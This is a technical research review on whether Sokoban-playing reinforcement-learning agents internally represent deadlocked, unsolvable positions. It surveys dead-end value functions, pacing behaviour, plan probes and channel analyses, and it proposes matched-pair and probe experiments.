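The 2019 work addressed exploration. An agent that learns by trying things can waste most of its training in dead-ends, especially when rewards are far away. The proposed remedy is an additional value function with its own reward: −1 on reaching an undesired ending and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, extend the theory to medical records. They prove that for an action a in state s,

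−Q*(s,a) = P(s,a) + F(s,a) + M(s,a)

Q* is the value of taking the action and then acting as well as possible. P is the probability that the action leads to a dead-end, F is the probability that it leads immediately to the undesired ending, and M is the probability that the undesired ending comes later through bad luck despite perfect decisions. The negative of Q* is therefore the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after taking the action. It equals 1 for every action if and only if the state is a dead-end.

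Sokoban is deterministic, so M is zero. If running out of time counts as the undesired ending, the lowest achievable probability of failure is 1 from a deadlocked position and 0 from a solvable one with enough time left. This value function would therefore mark exactly the deadlocked positions and the solvable ones without enough time left. In the one-box level, the fatal upward push would have a value of −1 and the correct step left a value of 0.

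Fatemi and colleagues use these values to cap the probability that a policy chooses each action. The cap is 1 + Q*(s,a), so the policy can choose an action with an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end at most 20% of the time. In Sokoban, the cap for a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable would be zero.

Discounting would make this label unreliable. At a discount factor of 0.97, a penalty of −1 that arrives 100 steps later is worth only about −0.05 now, so a newly deadlocked position would score almost the same as a safe one. Fatemi and colleagues also define a complementary value function, which gives +1 for a good ending and 0 otherwise. With perfect play, this function would still separate deadlocked from solvable Sokoban positions under discounting, since deadlocked positions would score exactly 0 and solvable ones would score above 0, though sometimes only slightly.

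The value must also assume the best possible play. If it assumes the agent's own policy instead, the undiscounted penalty gives the probability that this agent fails, which can be 1 even in a solvable position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery* that judging a state's safety by the policy that pursues the task makes agents too cautious. They instead use the policy that best avoids harm, ignoring the task's reward, and find that the harm it incurs can separate dead-ends from other states when the environment is deterministic.

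A learned value function is less exact than the theorem. In a small navigation game, Fatemi and colleagues stopped training slightly early and found that cut-offs of −0.7 and +0.7 on the two value functions identified dead-ends, with a few exceptions. They also studied intensive-care patients with sepsis, for whom a dead-end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever the treatment. There they applied cut-offs of −0.25 and +0.75 to the median value over 25 treatments. They warn doctors not to treat even the most serious flags as certain dead-ends.

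The DRC's critic, by contrast, learns to predict discounted reward under the agent's own play. The network could still develop an internal quantity like the dead-end value, but showing this requires a comparison in which ordinary value alone can't distinguish deadlocked states from solvable ones.

### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* consists of one solvable and one deadlocked position with nearly equal value and similar surface features. If a probe can still distinguish the two across many new pairs, it must be using information other than the value. To check that the matching has worked, researchers can test the critic's output alone, which should do no better than chance (50%).

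B and C have similar returns but would make a poor pair. Four boxes are off target in B and only one in C, so a probe could separate them just by counting unplaced boxes. A better partner for B is a solvable position that also starts with four boxes off target, which then reach their targets at steps 40, 50, 60 and 70. Its return is about −0.90, against −0.88 for B.

A probe could still separate this pair by the distance to the next reward, because the next box is 5 steps from its target in the deadlocked position and 40 steps away in the solvable one. A good test set needs pairs in which the deadlocked position is sometimes closer to the next reward and sometimes farther from it, or in which such differences cancel out. Other features to balance include the number of steps already played, the number of boxes touching walls, and whether the last push was irreversible.

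A probe meant to find value can pick up surface features instead, as happened in Pong, a much simpler game than Sokoban. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value inside Pong-playing agents using probes trained without labels, relying on the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. In some layers, the probes found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, not the value. In the part of the agent that chooses moves, only probes trained on labels from the value output found a value-like quantity. The researchers describe the work as initial exploration and did not measure the probes' accuracy, so it is best taken as an example of the problem.

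Matching positions on the critic's output rules out the possibility that a probe has merely recovered that number. But the critic might be inaccurate, and the network might hold a better estimate of future reward elsewhere, which the probe could have recovered instead. Researchers could therefore run the same agent from each position many times and also match positions on average return.

Even when B and C have equal value, a network that tracked only its own chance of finishing would separate them perfectly without representing solvability, because an agent in B can never finish, while one in C might always finish. Including solvable positions that the agent consistently fails to solve addresses this problem. Suppose that from one of these it places three boxes at steps 5, 10 and 15 and never manages the fourth. Its return is then −0.88 and its success rate is zero, both exactly as in B.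 The only difference is that the rules of the game would allow a better player to finish from this position but not from B.

The medium levels that DRC(3,3) fails should supply such positions, and an exhaustive search can identify them. If a probe separated them from true deadlocks, that would be strong evidence that the network represents solvability. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network, like a good human player, might recognise frozen boxes reliably and still be unable to distinguish a subtle deadlock from a hard puzzle.

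### Four explanations and their predictions

An agent that usually avoids deadlock might have a signal for unsolvability, a habit of avoiding certain pushes, or a lower value estimate for deadlocked states. It might also be responding to its own failure to form a complete plan. The table shows what network activity to expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Matched pair of equal value | Solvable position that the agent always fails | Deadlock with no telltale local pattern |
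|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit unsolvability signal | Signal present only in the deadlocked position | Signal absent | Signal present |
| Local rules against certain pushes | A difference only where a familiar bad pattern appears | No response, unless a harmless pattern looks like a bad one | No response |
| Failure to form a complete plan | A difference if the agent has a plan for the solvable position | Same response as to a deadlock | Plan stays incomplete |
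| Lower value estimate only | No difference | Same response as to a deadlock of equal value | A response only as far as predicted reward falls |

The two-box level provides a simple test for local rules. The player stands below a box at (2,2) and pushes it up into the top row. If the other box is at (2,4), the level remains solvable. If it is at (1,4), the push makes the level unsolvable, because the top row then has two boxes and only one target. The eight squares around the pushed box look the same in both cases, so a rule that used only those squares would treat both pushes alike. The DRC can pass information across the board before each move, so "local" is a matter of degree, and a convincing test would need to place the other box at varying distances.

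A failure to plan is harder to distinguish from an explicit deadlock signal, because no complete and correct plan exists for a deadlocked position. Extra thinking steps can help, since in a solvable position they may let the agent complete its plan, which would end the response. In a deadlock they can't produce a correct plan, though the network might wrongly settle on an impossible one. Solvable positions that the agent can't solve however long it thinks are again the most useful, because a failure to plan would cause the same response to them as to deadlocks.

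More than one of these explanations may be true. The policy could use local rules for corners while the critic responds to missing plans. Planning and value are also not entirely separate in this network. Taufeeque and colleagues argue in *Path Channels* that the activations that encode a plan also behave somewhat like a value that ignores step costs.

### What the critic seems to compute

The value-only explanation depends on how the network arrives at its value estimate. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the critic's output from the activations in each layer. They used positions from hard levels and left out the first five steps of each game, when the plan is still forming. They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the critic's output that a probe explains:

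R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and a probe that always predicted the average would score 0%.

| Input to the probe | R², depending on the layer |
|---|---|
| All squares of the board (6,400 numbers per layer) | 97.7–99.7% |
| Each channel averaged over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
| One square at a time | 41.0–79.2% |

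High scores for whole-board probes are expected in the top layer, which feeds the critic. The small drop in score from averaging is more informative, because averaging discards the location of every activation and keeps only a total for each channel. The critic's estimate therefore seems to depend mainly on these totals. The probes' target was the critic's own output, so the scores measure how easily a probe can read the estimate, not whether the estimate is right.

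The researchers think the whole-board and averaged probes are probably indirectly counting the squares that the agent will step on, a number they say "almost fully determines the value". Other probes had already shown that the network encodes where the agent will go. *Path Channels* similarly suggests that the critic itself probably counts the active squares in the path channels. Both are conjectures about the same trained network, and neither paper reports changing the count to see whether the value changes too.

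Such a count would work well in an ordinary winning game. With one box left and n steps to the finish, the return formula simplifies to

−3.33 + 14.67 × 0.97^n

This gives about 7.5 points at 10 steps, 2.6 at 30 and −1.0 at 60. If the agent rarely crosses its own path, it will visit about n squares, and a longer path means a lower value.

In a deadlock, the same count could make the value estimate badly wrong, though this is reasoning from the conjecture, which no experiment has tested in deadlocks. Suppose the agent walks round a loop of four squares until time runs out. It takes perhaps 100 more steps but visits only four different squares. A critic that used only the count would value the position at about 9.7, as if it were four steps from victory, when the true return is −3.17. If the network had no plan and the path channels were inactive, the count would be zero and the error slightly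 larger.

An accurate critic would therefore need something besides the count. The number of boxes off target is an obvious candidate, since Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that mark unsolved boxes and targets, and averaging such a channel over the board gives that number. The critic could then assign a low value to a deadlock because boxes remain but hardly any path is planned. It would assign the same low value to a solvable position for which the agent had no plan, so it would be detecting a failure to plan.

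The count could also give a roughly correct answer by accident. An agent that kept planning long, futile routes for a trapped box would have many active squares, so its value estimate would drop after the deadlock even though nothing in the network represented the level as unsolvable. Alternatively, an earlier layer might detect frozen boxes or other bad patterns and write the result to its own channel. The critic would receive that channel's average along with the others, and the averaged probe would still score well.

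The high R² scores also don't show how the critic behaves in deadlocks, because they cover all positions together. If the critic's outputs had a standard deviation of, for illustration, 4 points, an R² of 97.7% would leave typical errors of about 0.6 points, and 99.7% would leave about 0.2. Both errors are larger than the difference between B and C, which is only 0.1. Errors could also be much larger in deadlocked positions if these were a small part of the sample.

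The researchers also looked for separate values attached to different plans. With such values, the network could reject a plan that led to deadlock because its predicted reward was low. They found none in the output of the one-square probes, and they cite this to support their low-confidence conclusion that the network doesn't choose among complete plans by value. The network could still compare complete plans using some quantity that a probe for the critic's output would miss.

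Much of this could be tested by using exact labels with the existing value probes. Scoring the probes separately on solvable and deadlocked positions would show whether the same totals predict the critic's output in both. Comparing that output with the agent's actual returns would show whether it reflects the lost reward at all. If the critic's output were still lower in deadlocked positions than in solvable ones with the same numbers of planned squares and unplaced boxes, the difference would have to come from other information in the network.

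## Observing how agents behave before and after a deadlock

An agent's play can show how it treats pushes that it can't undo and whether it acts differently once a level is unsolvable, but it can show only indirectly what the agent's network represents. Researchers have studied play before a deadlock in some detail, but have hardly studied play after one.

### What extra thinking time changes

When Taufeeque and colleagues gave their DRC(3,3) six thinking steps at the start of each level, its solve rate rose from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. On medium levels, it solved slightly fewer with longer waits of up to 16 steps than with six. Bush and colleagues' network also solved more medium and hard levels when given up to five thinking steps, in tests on 1,000 levels of each difficulty.

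The overall gain on medium levels combines larger changes in both directions:

| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of medium levels (%) |
|---|---|
| Solved, previously failed | 6.87 |
| Failed, previously solved | 2.23 |
| Solved both times, higher return | 18.98 |
| Solved both times, same return | 50.16 |
| Solved both times, lower return | 5.26 |
| Failed both times, same or higher return | 15.14 |
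| Failed both times, lower return | 1.36 |

Thinking therefore lets the agent solve about 29% of the levels it would otherwise fail, but makes it fail about 3% of those it would otherwise solve. On one level from outside Boxoban, the agent succeeds with up to 16 thinking steps and fails with 32 or more.

The weights are the same with and without thinking steps, so on the levels the agent solves only with thinking steps, the network could find a solution but the agent moved too soon. This doesn't show that deadlock caused the failures. The shortest solutions tend to be longer on levels that need more thinking, which gives the agent more chances to make a push that leaves the level unsolvable but also makes it easier to run out of time. In their plain-language summary, Taufeeque and colleagues conjecture that thinking helps the agent avoid moves that look good at first but leave a box stuck.

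Most of the benefit of thinking appears in the first 70 million steps of training. After that, it keeps growing on hard levels but shrinks on medium ones, perhaps because the network learns better rules of thumb for medium levels. If so, the same agent may avoid some deadlocks using rules of thumb and others by planning.

### Placing the first box too early

The best evidence for the conjecture comes from the order and timing of the boxes. On levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps but fails without them, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent without thinking time pushes the first box onto a target about four steps earlier, on average, than in the successful solution. With thinking, the first three boxes arrive later and the fourth arrives sooner. The figure for the fourth box is weaker evidence, because the agent finished none of these levels without thinking time and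 so has no real finishing time to compare.

Some of the delay could come from the forced wait, since the agent can't make a bad push while it can't move. But even without thinking steps, the first box takes more than six steps on average to reach a target. The researchers infer that on many levels the extra time must have led the agent to a better solution, not just postponed a bad push.

The small level below shows how an early reward can be a trap.

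```
#######
#  @ ##
# ##$##
# $ ..#
#######
```

The player can go right and then down, which pushes the upper box onto the left-hand target and earns +1 on the second step. The level is then unsolvable, because that box blocks the only way to the other target. The wall stops the box from going down, and the player can't get to either side of it to push it along the row because the lower box blocks the corridor.

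The correct solution takes 16 moves. The player walks round to the left end of the bottom row, pushes the lower box past the first target to the second, then walks back and pushes the upper box down. Under the usual rewards and discount, the return is about 6.5, compared with −2.3 for taking the early +1 and then being stuck until step 120.

On most levels, though, placing a box early has no downside, and discounting makes a box placed at step 10 worth about 0.09 points more than one placed at step 14. Training on many such levels could easily produce a habit of placing boxes as soon as possible, which fails on the few levels where the order matters.

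One of the researchers' own cases has this kind of problem. On the medium level mentioned earlier, the agent without thinking time pushes box C one square to the right, then cuts box B off from its target while moving box A. With six thinking steps, the agent first pushes A to its target, which leaves enough room for B and then C, and it solves the level. An exhaustive search from each position would show whether the first push on C had already made the level unsolvable, or whether it was still solvable when the agent began to move A.

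The case shows that more computation can prevent a deadlock, but the network may not need to represent deadlock to avoid one. A complete, correct plan never passes through a deadlocked position, so an agent that finds and follows one stays safe even if nothing in its network marks the alternatives as unsolvable. When the agent failed without thinking time, it pushed before it had a safe plan.

### Pacing

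Even when it isn't forced to wait, the agent sometimes gets extra computation by walking in a loop back to the same square without touching any box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing*. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 but gives the network three more ticks.

The researchers recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, after merging overlapping ones. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. Giving the agent six thinking steps first removed about 75% of these early cycles. In the smaller DRC(1,1), extra thinking removed more than 60% of them.

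In another experiment, the researchers waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle of N steps and made it stand still and think for N steps instead. On at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps. The agent started no new cycle in the next N steps in 98.8% of cases after a real N-step cycle, compared with 82.4% after N thinking steps. Thinking steps are therefore a good but imperfect substitute for cycles.

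The plan also improves faster than usual during a cycle. The researchers used a probe to read the planned box moves from the network's activations. The plan's F1 score rose by 1.40 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 points per step on other levels at similar times but outside any cycle.

Pacing might still be a leftover from incomplete training. The researchers argue against this by pointing out that their ResNet trained for just as long and almost never goes in cycles. But the ResNet has no memory, so once it enters a cycle it stays there, which creates a much stronger training pressure against cycles. The DRC loses only a few tenths of a point and some time in a short cycle. The comparison shows that training can remove cycles when they greatly reduce the score, but it is weaker evidence about cycles that reduce it only slightly.

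Together, these results are good evidence that pacing gives the network useful time to plan. It is less clear whether pacing also shows caution about irreversible pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it might, since on some levels one wrong step early makes the puzzle unsolvable. But ordinary reward could produce such caution even if the agent has no concept of deadlock. Suppose an agent paces for four steps at the start of the small level above and then always plays correctly. The delay lowers its return from about 6.5 to 5.4, but pacing is still worthwhile if the agent would otherwise make the fatal push more than about 13% of the time.

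The agent also doubles back when the choice is harmless. In a custom level with one box next to a target and two equally good routes, it walked three steps to the right, returned to the start and took the left-hand route. It seems to have been choosing between routes, with no dangerous push to avoid. An unfinished plan would explain both this behaviour and the pacing on difficult levels.

Exact labels would help researchers separate the two explanations. They could find positions where the agent is about to push a box and count how many of the available pushes cause a deadlock. If the agent paces more when such a push is available, even after the positions are matched for solution length and for how complete the agent's plan is, its pacing responds to the risk of deadlock. If the difference disappears after matching, pacing probably responds to an incomplete plan. Researchers could also test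 positions where some pushes are irreversible but none cause a deadlock.

### Going round in circles after the level is lost

The main published evidence on how agents play after a deadlock is a passing remark by Taufeeque and colleagues. When they counted cycles, they excluded those that came after the last box the agent placed in a game, explaining that an agent that "sees a level is locked" goes round in cycles until the time limit. Excluding these cycles was sensible in a study of pacing, but it also removed the data needed to test the remark. They report no comparison with solvable positions and no count of how often the agent circles in positions known to be deadlocked.

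Circling is also unavoidable for any agent that has stopped pushing boxes, because only the player's square can change. A level with 35 floor squares and four boxes leaves at most 31 squares for the player, so the agent must return to an earlier position within 31 moves. With 100 steps left, it will do this several times. An explanation of the circling therefore needs to explain why the agent stops pushing.

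A signal for unsolvability could make the agent stop, but so could the lack of a useful plan. If the network has no route for any remaining box, nothing directs the agent towards a box, and it will wander. It would also wander in a solvable position that is too hard for it. The exclusion rule doesn't separate deadlocks from these positions either, because an agent can fail to place any more boxes in a level that still has a solution.

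Low expected reward is a weaker explanation. Once no more boxes can reach targets, the agent loses 0.1 reward per step whether it circles or pushes the unplaced boxes around, as long as it leaves the placed boxes alone. The reward therefore favors neither behavior during training. A learned tendency to avoid certain pushes could still keep the agent away from trapped boxes.

The network may not even represent that it is in a cycle. A probe trained to detect cycles scored an F1 of 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes, and the researchers conclude that the network doesn't represent them. It could still represent that the level can no longer be solved, but the word "sees" in their remark is stronger than the evidence supports.

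### Two boxes for one target

On at least one level, the agent fails but keeps moving boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues report that it pushes one of two boxes on the right-hand side onto a target, takes it off to make room for the other, and repeats this indefinitely. Each exchange earns a reward of 1 and loses 1, so the agent gains nothing while still incurring a penalty for each step.

They compare this to *Sussman's anomaly*, which Gerald Sussman described in 1973. It arises when a planner completes one goal before starting on the next, then has to undo the first to reach the second. The researchers say that such failures are rare and that the network can usually handle boxes whose moves depend on one another.

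The description isn't enough to tell whether the position is deadlocked. If the agent returns to exactly the same positions, each can be reached from the others, so they are either all solvable or all deadlocked. The level was solvable at the start, but an earlier push may have made it unsolvable. If neither box can reach another target, this is an impossible assignment of the kind described earlier, and the agent keeps trying as if it could work. If one of the boxes can still reach another target and the level is still solvable, the agent is failing to find the solution.

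In both cases, the agent's plans for the two boxes conflict. This fits a later finding by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), who report in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of *Path Channels*, that the network processes each box separately and has no single representation of the whole position. They can't yet explain how it determines when to switch from one box to another. A network that processes boxes separately could be good at finding a route for each one and still miss a deadlock that exists only because two boxes need the same target.

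The case also shows that circling alone would be a poor test of deadlock. An agent that keeps exchanging two boxes pushes constantly and never circles, but it may be just as stuck as an agent that does.

### A proper behavioural test

A better test would start the same agent in many matched pairs of solvable and deadlocked positions, and also in solvable positions that it fails every time, then compare its behavior across the groups.

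The medium validation set should contain enough suitable positions. It has 50,000 levels, and the agent fails about 23.4% of them, which gives some 11,700 failed games to search. If the agent gave up in 60% of positions in one group and 40% in another, about 95 positions per group would usually be enough to detect the difference, provided they came from different levels.

Starting the agent in a position with an empty memory removes any clues from earlier moves, but it also makes the position look like the start of a level, where the agent often paces anyway. A researcher could easily mistake this pacing for a response to deadlock. Giving the agent six thinking steps before its first move should remove much of the pacing. The researcher should also run the agent through the moves that led to each position, keeping its memory, because this is how it normally reaches a deadlock.

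For each game, the researcher would then record:

- how often the agent pushes a box, and how often it pushes the same boxes back and forth;
- how many steps it spends in cycles that leave every box where it was;
- how many more boxes it places on targets and leaves there, compared with the largest number that an exhaustive search finds possible.

Every comparison should cover the same number of moves, perhaps the first 20. If one of the games ends sooner, the comparison should stop at that point for all matched positions. Otherwise the deadlocked games would show more cycling simply because they last longer.

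The count of placed boxes is especially useful in a deadlock like position B, described earlier, where three boxes can still reach targets. An agent trying to maximise reward should place those three, even if its network represents that the level is lost. If it circles instead, it forgoes reward, and the position's low value can't explain why. If it also circles in solvable positions that it always fails, the likely cause is a missing plan. A strong difference between its behaviour in deadlocked positions and in these difficult solvable ones would be the best behavioural sign that the agent responds to unsolvability itself.

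An agent that keeps placing boxes after a deadlock may still have a deadlock signal, since placing boxes is the best way to play whether or not the level is solvable. The researcher could therefore add positions in which the agent must give up a reward to win. The only solution would require temporarily taking a box off its target, and each position would have a deadlocked version in which exhaustive search shows that the same move can't increase the number of boxes placed. An agent that moves the box only in the solvable version is responding to something closer to solvability than immediate reward. It may be responding to having found a complete plan, so the test would still need solvable positions in which the agent never finds one.

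## Probing hidden activations for deadlock

A network could contain a deadlock signal that hardly affects its play, and researchers can test for one by training a probe on the activations. Most probes trained on Sokoban agents predict what the agent will do. Bush and colleagues define a property of this kind as a function of the board, a square, the earlier observations and the network's weights, because the agent's future moves depend on all of these. A deadlock label depends only on the position.

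### Squares the agent never uses again

Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent will next enter each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. The label for each is one of four directions, or NEVER if the event won't happen in the rest of the episode.

The training data came from 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels (106,600 steps), and the test data from 1,000 episodes on unfiltered validation levels (25,700 steps). The researchers trained separate probes for each layer, using its cell state after the last tick of each step. A 1×1 probe takes the activations at a single square, while a 3×3 probe also takes those of its eight neighbours and has 1,440 weights. Baseline probes receive the raw board at the same squares. The table gives macro F1, calculated for this report by averaging the published scores for the five labels.

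| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next entry, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next entry, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next box push, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Probes on the activations do far better than the baselines. Letting each probe read nine squares instead of one doubles the baseline scores but improves the activation probes' scores much less, and the same holds for 5×5 and 7×7 patches. The network therefore seems to store its plan for a square mostly at that square.

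NEVER is the closest label to deadlock in these experiments. If a box is off target and the true box-push label of its square is NEVER, the box will stay there and the agent will fail the level. But most NEVER squares don't indicate failure. Roughly nine in ten squares have the label, judging by the baseline's precision and recall, and these include walls, unused floor and squares holding boxes that are on their targets for good.

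Even for a box off target, the NEVER label describes what the agent will do, not what the rules allow. It includes boxes that the agent could still push onto a target but never does, and it excludes trapped boxes that the agent keeps pushing. After the bad push in the first example level, for instance, the player can still slide the box along the top wall. If it does, the box's square is labelled "left" or "right" even though the level is lost.

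The high scores are also almost no evidence that the probe recognizes abandoned boxes. In layer 2, the 1×1 probe finds 99.4% of the squares labelled NEVER for box pushes. The 25,700 test boards have 64 squares each, about 1.64 million in total, and some 1.5 million of these are NEVER. Missing 0.6% of the NEVER squares means about 8,600 errors. The agent solves 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels, so it probably failed about 27 of the 1,000 test games, each lasting about 120 steps. Even if every failed game had one abandoned box throughout, that would be only 27 × 120 = 3,240 squares. The probe could have misclassified all of them and still scored 99.4%. Scoring the existing probe only on squares that hold an unplaced box would show how well it does there.

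### Variations on the plan probes

In their appendices, Bush and colleagues try some alternative labels. One drops the directions and records only whether the agent will push a box off the square at any later point. Probes score only slightly higher on this label than on the directional one. The researchers conclude that the network has learned the directions too, since the simpler label would otherwise be much easier to predict.

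Another version labels each square with the direction from which the next box will arrive. Probes for this score slightly lower when given only one square, but the NEVER label is more useful for studying failure. On an empty target, it means that no box will ever fill that target. It therefore applies in the example of the box sliding along the top wall, because the target stays empty however often the box moves. The label still depends on how the agent plays, and the published scores don't separate empty targets from other squares.

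The researchers also trained whole-board probes, with 10,240 weights each, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes beat the raw-board baseline only modestly, so the network doesn't seem to store its plan as a list of timed moves. A whole-board probe for deadlock could also do little better than the baseline if the network doesn't represent deadlock linearly, even though the probe has many more weights than the 1×1 probes.

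Taufeeque and colleagues used data better suited to probing for deadlock, because it comes from hard levels, which the agent often fails. For each square, their direction probes take the hidden and cell states of all three layers, 192 numbers in total. They report F1 scores of 86.4% for the direction of future box moves, 72.3% for the agent's own moves, 74.2% for which box it will move next and 54.3% for which target it will fill next. Other probes predict the next action, the critic's output and whether the agent is in a cycle, but none of their probes predicts deadlock.

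They also mention a probe for "possible box directions", with about 30% accuracy, but don't define its label. If the label is the set of directions in which the player could push a box, it follows from the rules of the game and is empty for a frozen box. Without a definition or a baseline, the low accuracy is weak evidence that the network lacks this information.

### Looking through the network's own features

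A probe can find only the property it was trained on, but researchers can also start from the network and examine what each part responds to. Taufeeque and colleagues did this in *Path Channels*, manually inspecting all 96 channels of the DRC(3,3)'s hidden state.

| What the channels respond to | Number |
|---|---|
| Future box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
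| Moves in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

The paper doesn't describe any channel as representing deadlock. It mentions "deadlock prevention heuristics" in passing, in connection with negative activations in some path channels, but doesn't assign a channel to them.

A few channels come close enough to representing deadlock to be worth testing. The researchers say L1H25 (channel 25 of the second layer, counting layers from zero) marks boxes, walls and all possible paths to the targets. If these paths followed the rules for pushing boxes, a box that wasn't on any path would be on a dead square. But the description is informal, and the researchers think the channel is probably involved in search at the start of a level. Another channel, L2H7, marks boxes and targets that are still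 unsolved. It should respond to an unplaced box whether or not the box can still reach a target.

At one square near the edge of the board, L2H25 seems to track either the value or the number of steps played. It is constant during the first half of an episode and rises steadily in the second half. On unfiltered levels, an episode that reaches step 100 has probably gone wrong, so a channel that only tracked the number of steps could be mistaken for a deadlock detector.

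The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious place to look for an undiscovered deadlock signal. The researchers call them "not very useful", but a signal that matters only in rare positions could easily look useless on most levels. They also used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from 17 features. Five describe the current board (the agent, floor, unplaced boxes, placed boxes and empty targets), and 12 describe future moves of the agent and the boxes. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 40% for the unlabelled channels, compared with 66% for the box-movement channels, so much of what the unlabelled channels do remains unexplained.

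None of the 17 features describes dead squares, frozen boxes or solvability, so a channel that tracked one of these could have gone unlabeled. Adding the exact deadlock label as an eighteenth feature would be a simple first test. The same gap exists for the four other networks in *Path Channels*, which used an automatic method that looks only for channels that predict movement and found between 28 and 36 per network.

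A signal might also be spread over several channels, so Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such signals by training *sparse autoencoders* on their DRC(3,3). A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of them, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. These autoencoders took as input the 32 hidden-state numbers at one square, and their dictionaries had between 512 and 2,048 features. The one described for the last layer uses eight features at a time.

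The interpretable features they list are "Target", "Unsolved", "Solved" and the agent's next move in each of the four directions. "Solved" marks a target with a box on it, and "Unsolved" marks boxes and targets that aren't yet matched up, so neither name refers to whether the level can be solved. At the start of a solvable level with no boxes on targets, "Unsolved" is active on all four boxes. "Solved" stays active on a box that has frozen on its target and blocks the way for another box.

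The autoencoders produced no interpretable feature that single channels didn't already contain. The "Unsolved" feature had an F1 of 90.7%, against 92.8% for the matching channel, and "Solved" had 91.6% against 93.0%. This is weak evidence against a deadlock feature, because the researchers chose autoencoders partly by looking for interpretable features and accepted any that explained more than 90% of the variance. A feature that is active in only a few positions could be in the unexplained variance.

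### Plan probes on other networks

Researchers could also look for deadlock in other networks that contain plans. Bush and colleagues trained a single-layer DRC(1,9) and a nine-layer DRC(9,1), which solved 84.9% and 94.2% of unseen levels, respectively, after 100 million steps. Probes found both box plans and agent plans in the DRC(1,9). In the DRC(9,1), they robustly found box plans only in layers 6 to 8 and agent plans only in layers 8 and 9. A deadlock probe that fails on one layer may therefore succeed on another.

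Taufeeque and colleagues trained box-direction probes on a DRC(1,1) and on their ResNet. For the DRC(1,1) probe, they report an F1 of 72.3% in the text but 60% in a figure caption. This probe predicts nearby moves well and distant ones less well. A ResNet probe that takes 1,024 numbers from across all the layers reached an F1 of 84.5%, about the same as the DRC(3,3) probe. Probes on single ResNet layers reached at most 63.9%.

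The ResNet solves far fewer medium levels than DRC(3,3), but a plan probe can score equally well on both because its score measures how well it predicts the agent's later moves. If an agent plans a push that makes the level unsolvable and then makes that push, the probe's prediction counts as correct. A high F1 therefore shows that the activations contain information about the agent's future moves, but not that those moves lead to a solution.

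The ResNet would still be convenient for a deadlock probe. It has no memory, so a position always produces the same activations, however the agent reached it. In a DRC, a probe might instead detect traces of the moves that led to the deadlock.

### The missing deadlock probe

A limited search that included papers from 2026 found no published probe that separates solvable from deadlocked positions in any Sokoban agent. Two 2026 papers study closely related questions in different ways.

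Baghal (2026), in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion*, trained a network to generate Boxoban-style levels by having it fill in hidden squares of real levels. The network received no solver results or solvability labels, yet 77.4% of the 50,000 levels it generated were solvable. Removing a single wall made 94.5% of the rest solvable. The network had assigned these walls a median probability of 0.45 when it placed them, compared with 0.93 for the other inner walls of the same levels.

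The low probabilities are suggestive, but they show only that the network was less confident about those walls. Baghal tested the finished levels, not the network's activations, and the network doesn't play the game. The result may also come simply from local patterns. The 3×3 patterns in the generated levels matched the training levels almost as closely as those in real levels the network had never seen did. A level that looks right in every small patch may usually be solvable, just as a position with a box in a corner usually isn't. A deadlock probe could also succeed by relying on such local patterns.

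Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, asks whether agents that earn reward also learn the state of their task. Each task is a small machine whose state is known to the researcher but hidden from the agent, which partly controls it. Allchin compares each agent's reward with the best achievable and probes its network for the true state. In one class of machines, where no input leads two different states to the same next state, agents failed the state probe in 86 of 103 cases. Most of the agents that failed also earned little reward, and agents rarely earned high reward without learning the state.

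Sokoban doesn't belong to that class, because a step to the right can produce the same position whether the player just pushed the box there or it was there already. The board also shows the full state, so the network only has to work out what follows from it. But both measurements carry over well. An exhaustive search gives the best achievable return from any Boxoban position, so a researcher could report how close an agent comes to that return and, separately, how well a probe predicts deadlock from the agent's activations.

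### What the probe should predict

The positions should come from games on medium or hard levels, with labels from the exhaustive search described earlier. All positions from the same level should go into the same set, either training or test, or the probe could learn to recognise particular levels. The deadlock labels don't change as the agent learns, so one set of labelled positions would work for every stage of training. Bush and colleagues had to collect new data for each stage, since their labels depend on how the agent plays.

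The probe could take several forms. The sizes below are for one layer of DRC(3,3), counting both its hidden state and its cell state.

| Form | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole board | 6,400 numbers, or 64 if each channel is averaged | Is the position deadlocked? |
| One box | 64 numbers at its square, or 576 from a 3×3 patch | Does this box help to cause a deadlock? |
| One square | The same | Is this a dead square? |

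The whole-board probe addresses the main question, but it needs a lot of data. Taking one deadlocked and one solvable position from each of the roughly 11,700 medium levels that the agent fails gives at most 23,400 examples for 6,400 weights. Averaging each channel over the board avoids this problem but loses a signal's location.

The label for the single-box version must account for deadlocks that exist only because of how boxes combine. A researcher could test each of the 15 non-empty subsets of the four boxes by removing the other boxes from the board and checking whether the subset has a solution. A box then counts as a cause if it belongs to an unsolvable subset that becomes solvable when any one of its boxes is removed. In the impossible assignment from the two-box level, the smallest unsolvable subset contains both boxes, so both are labeled as causes.

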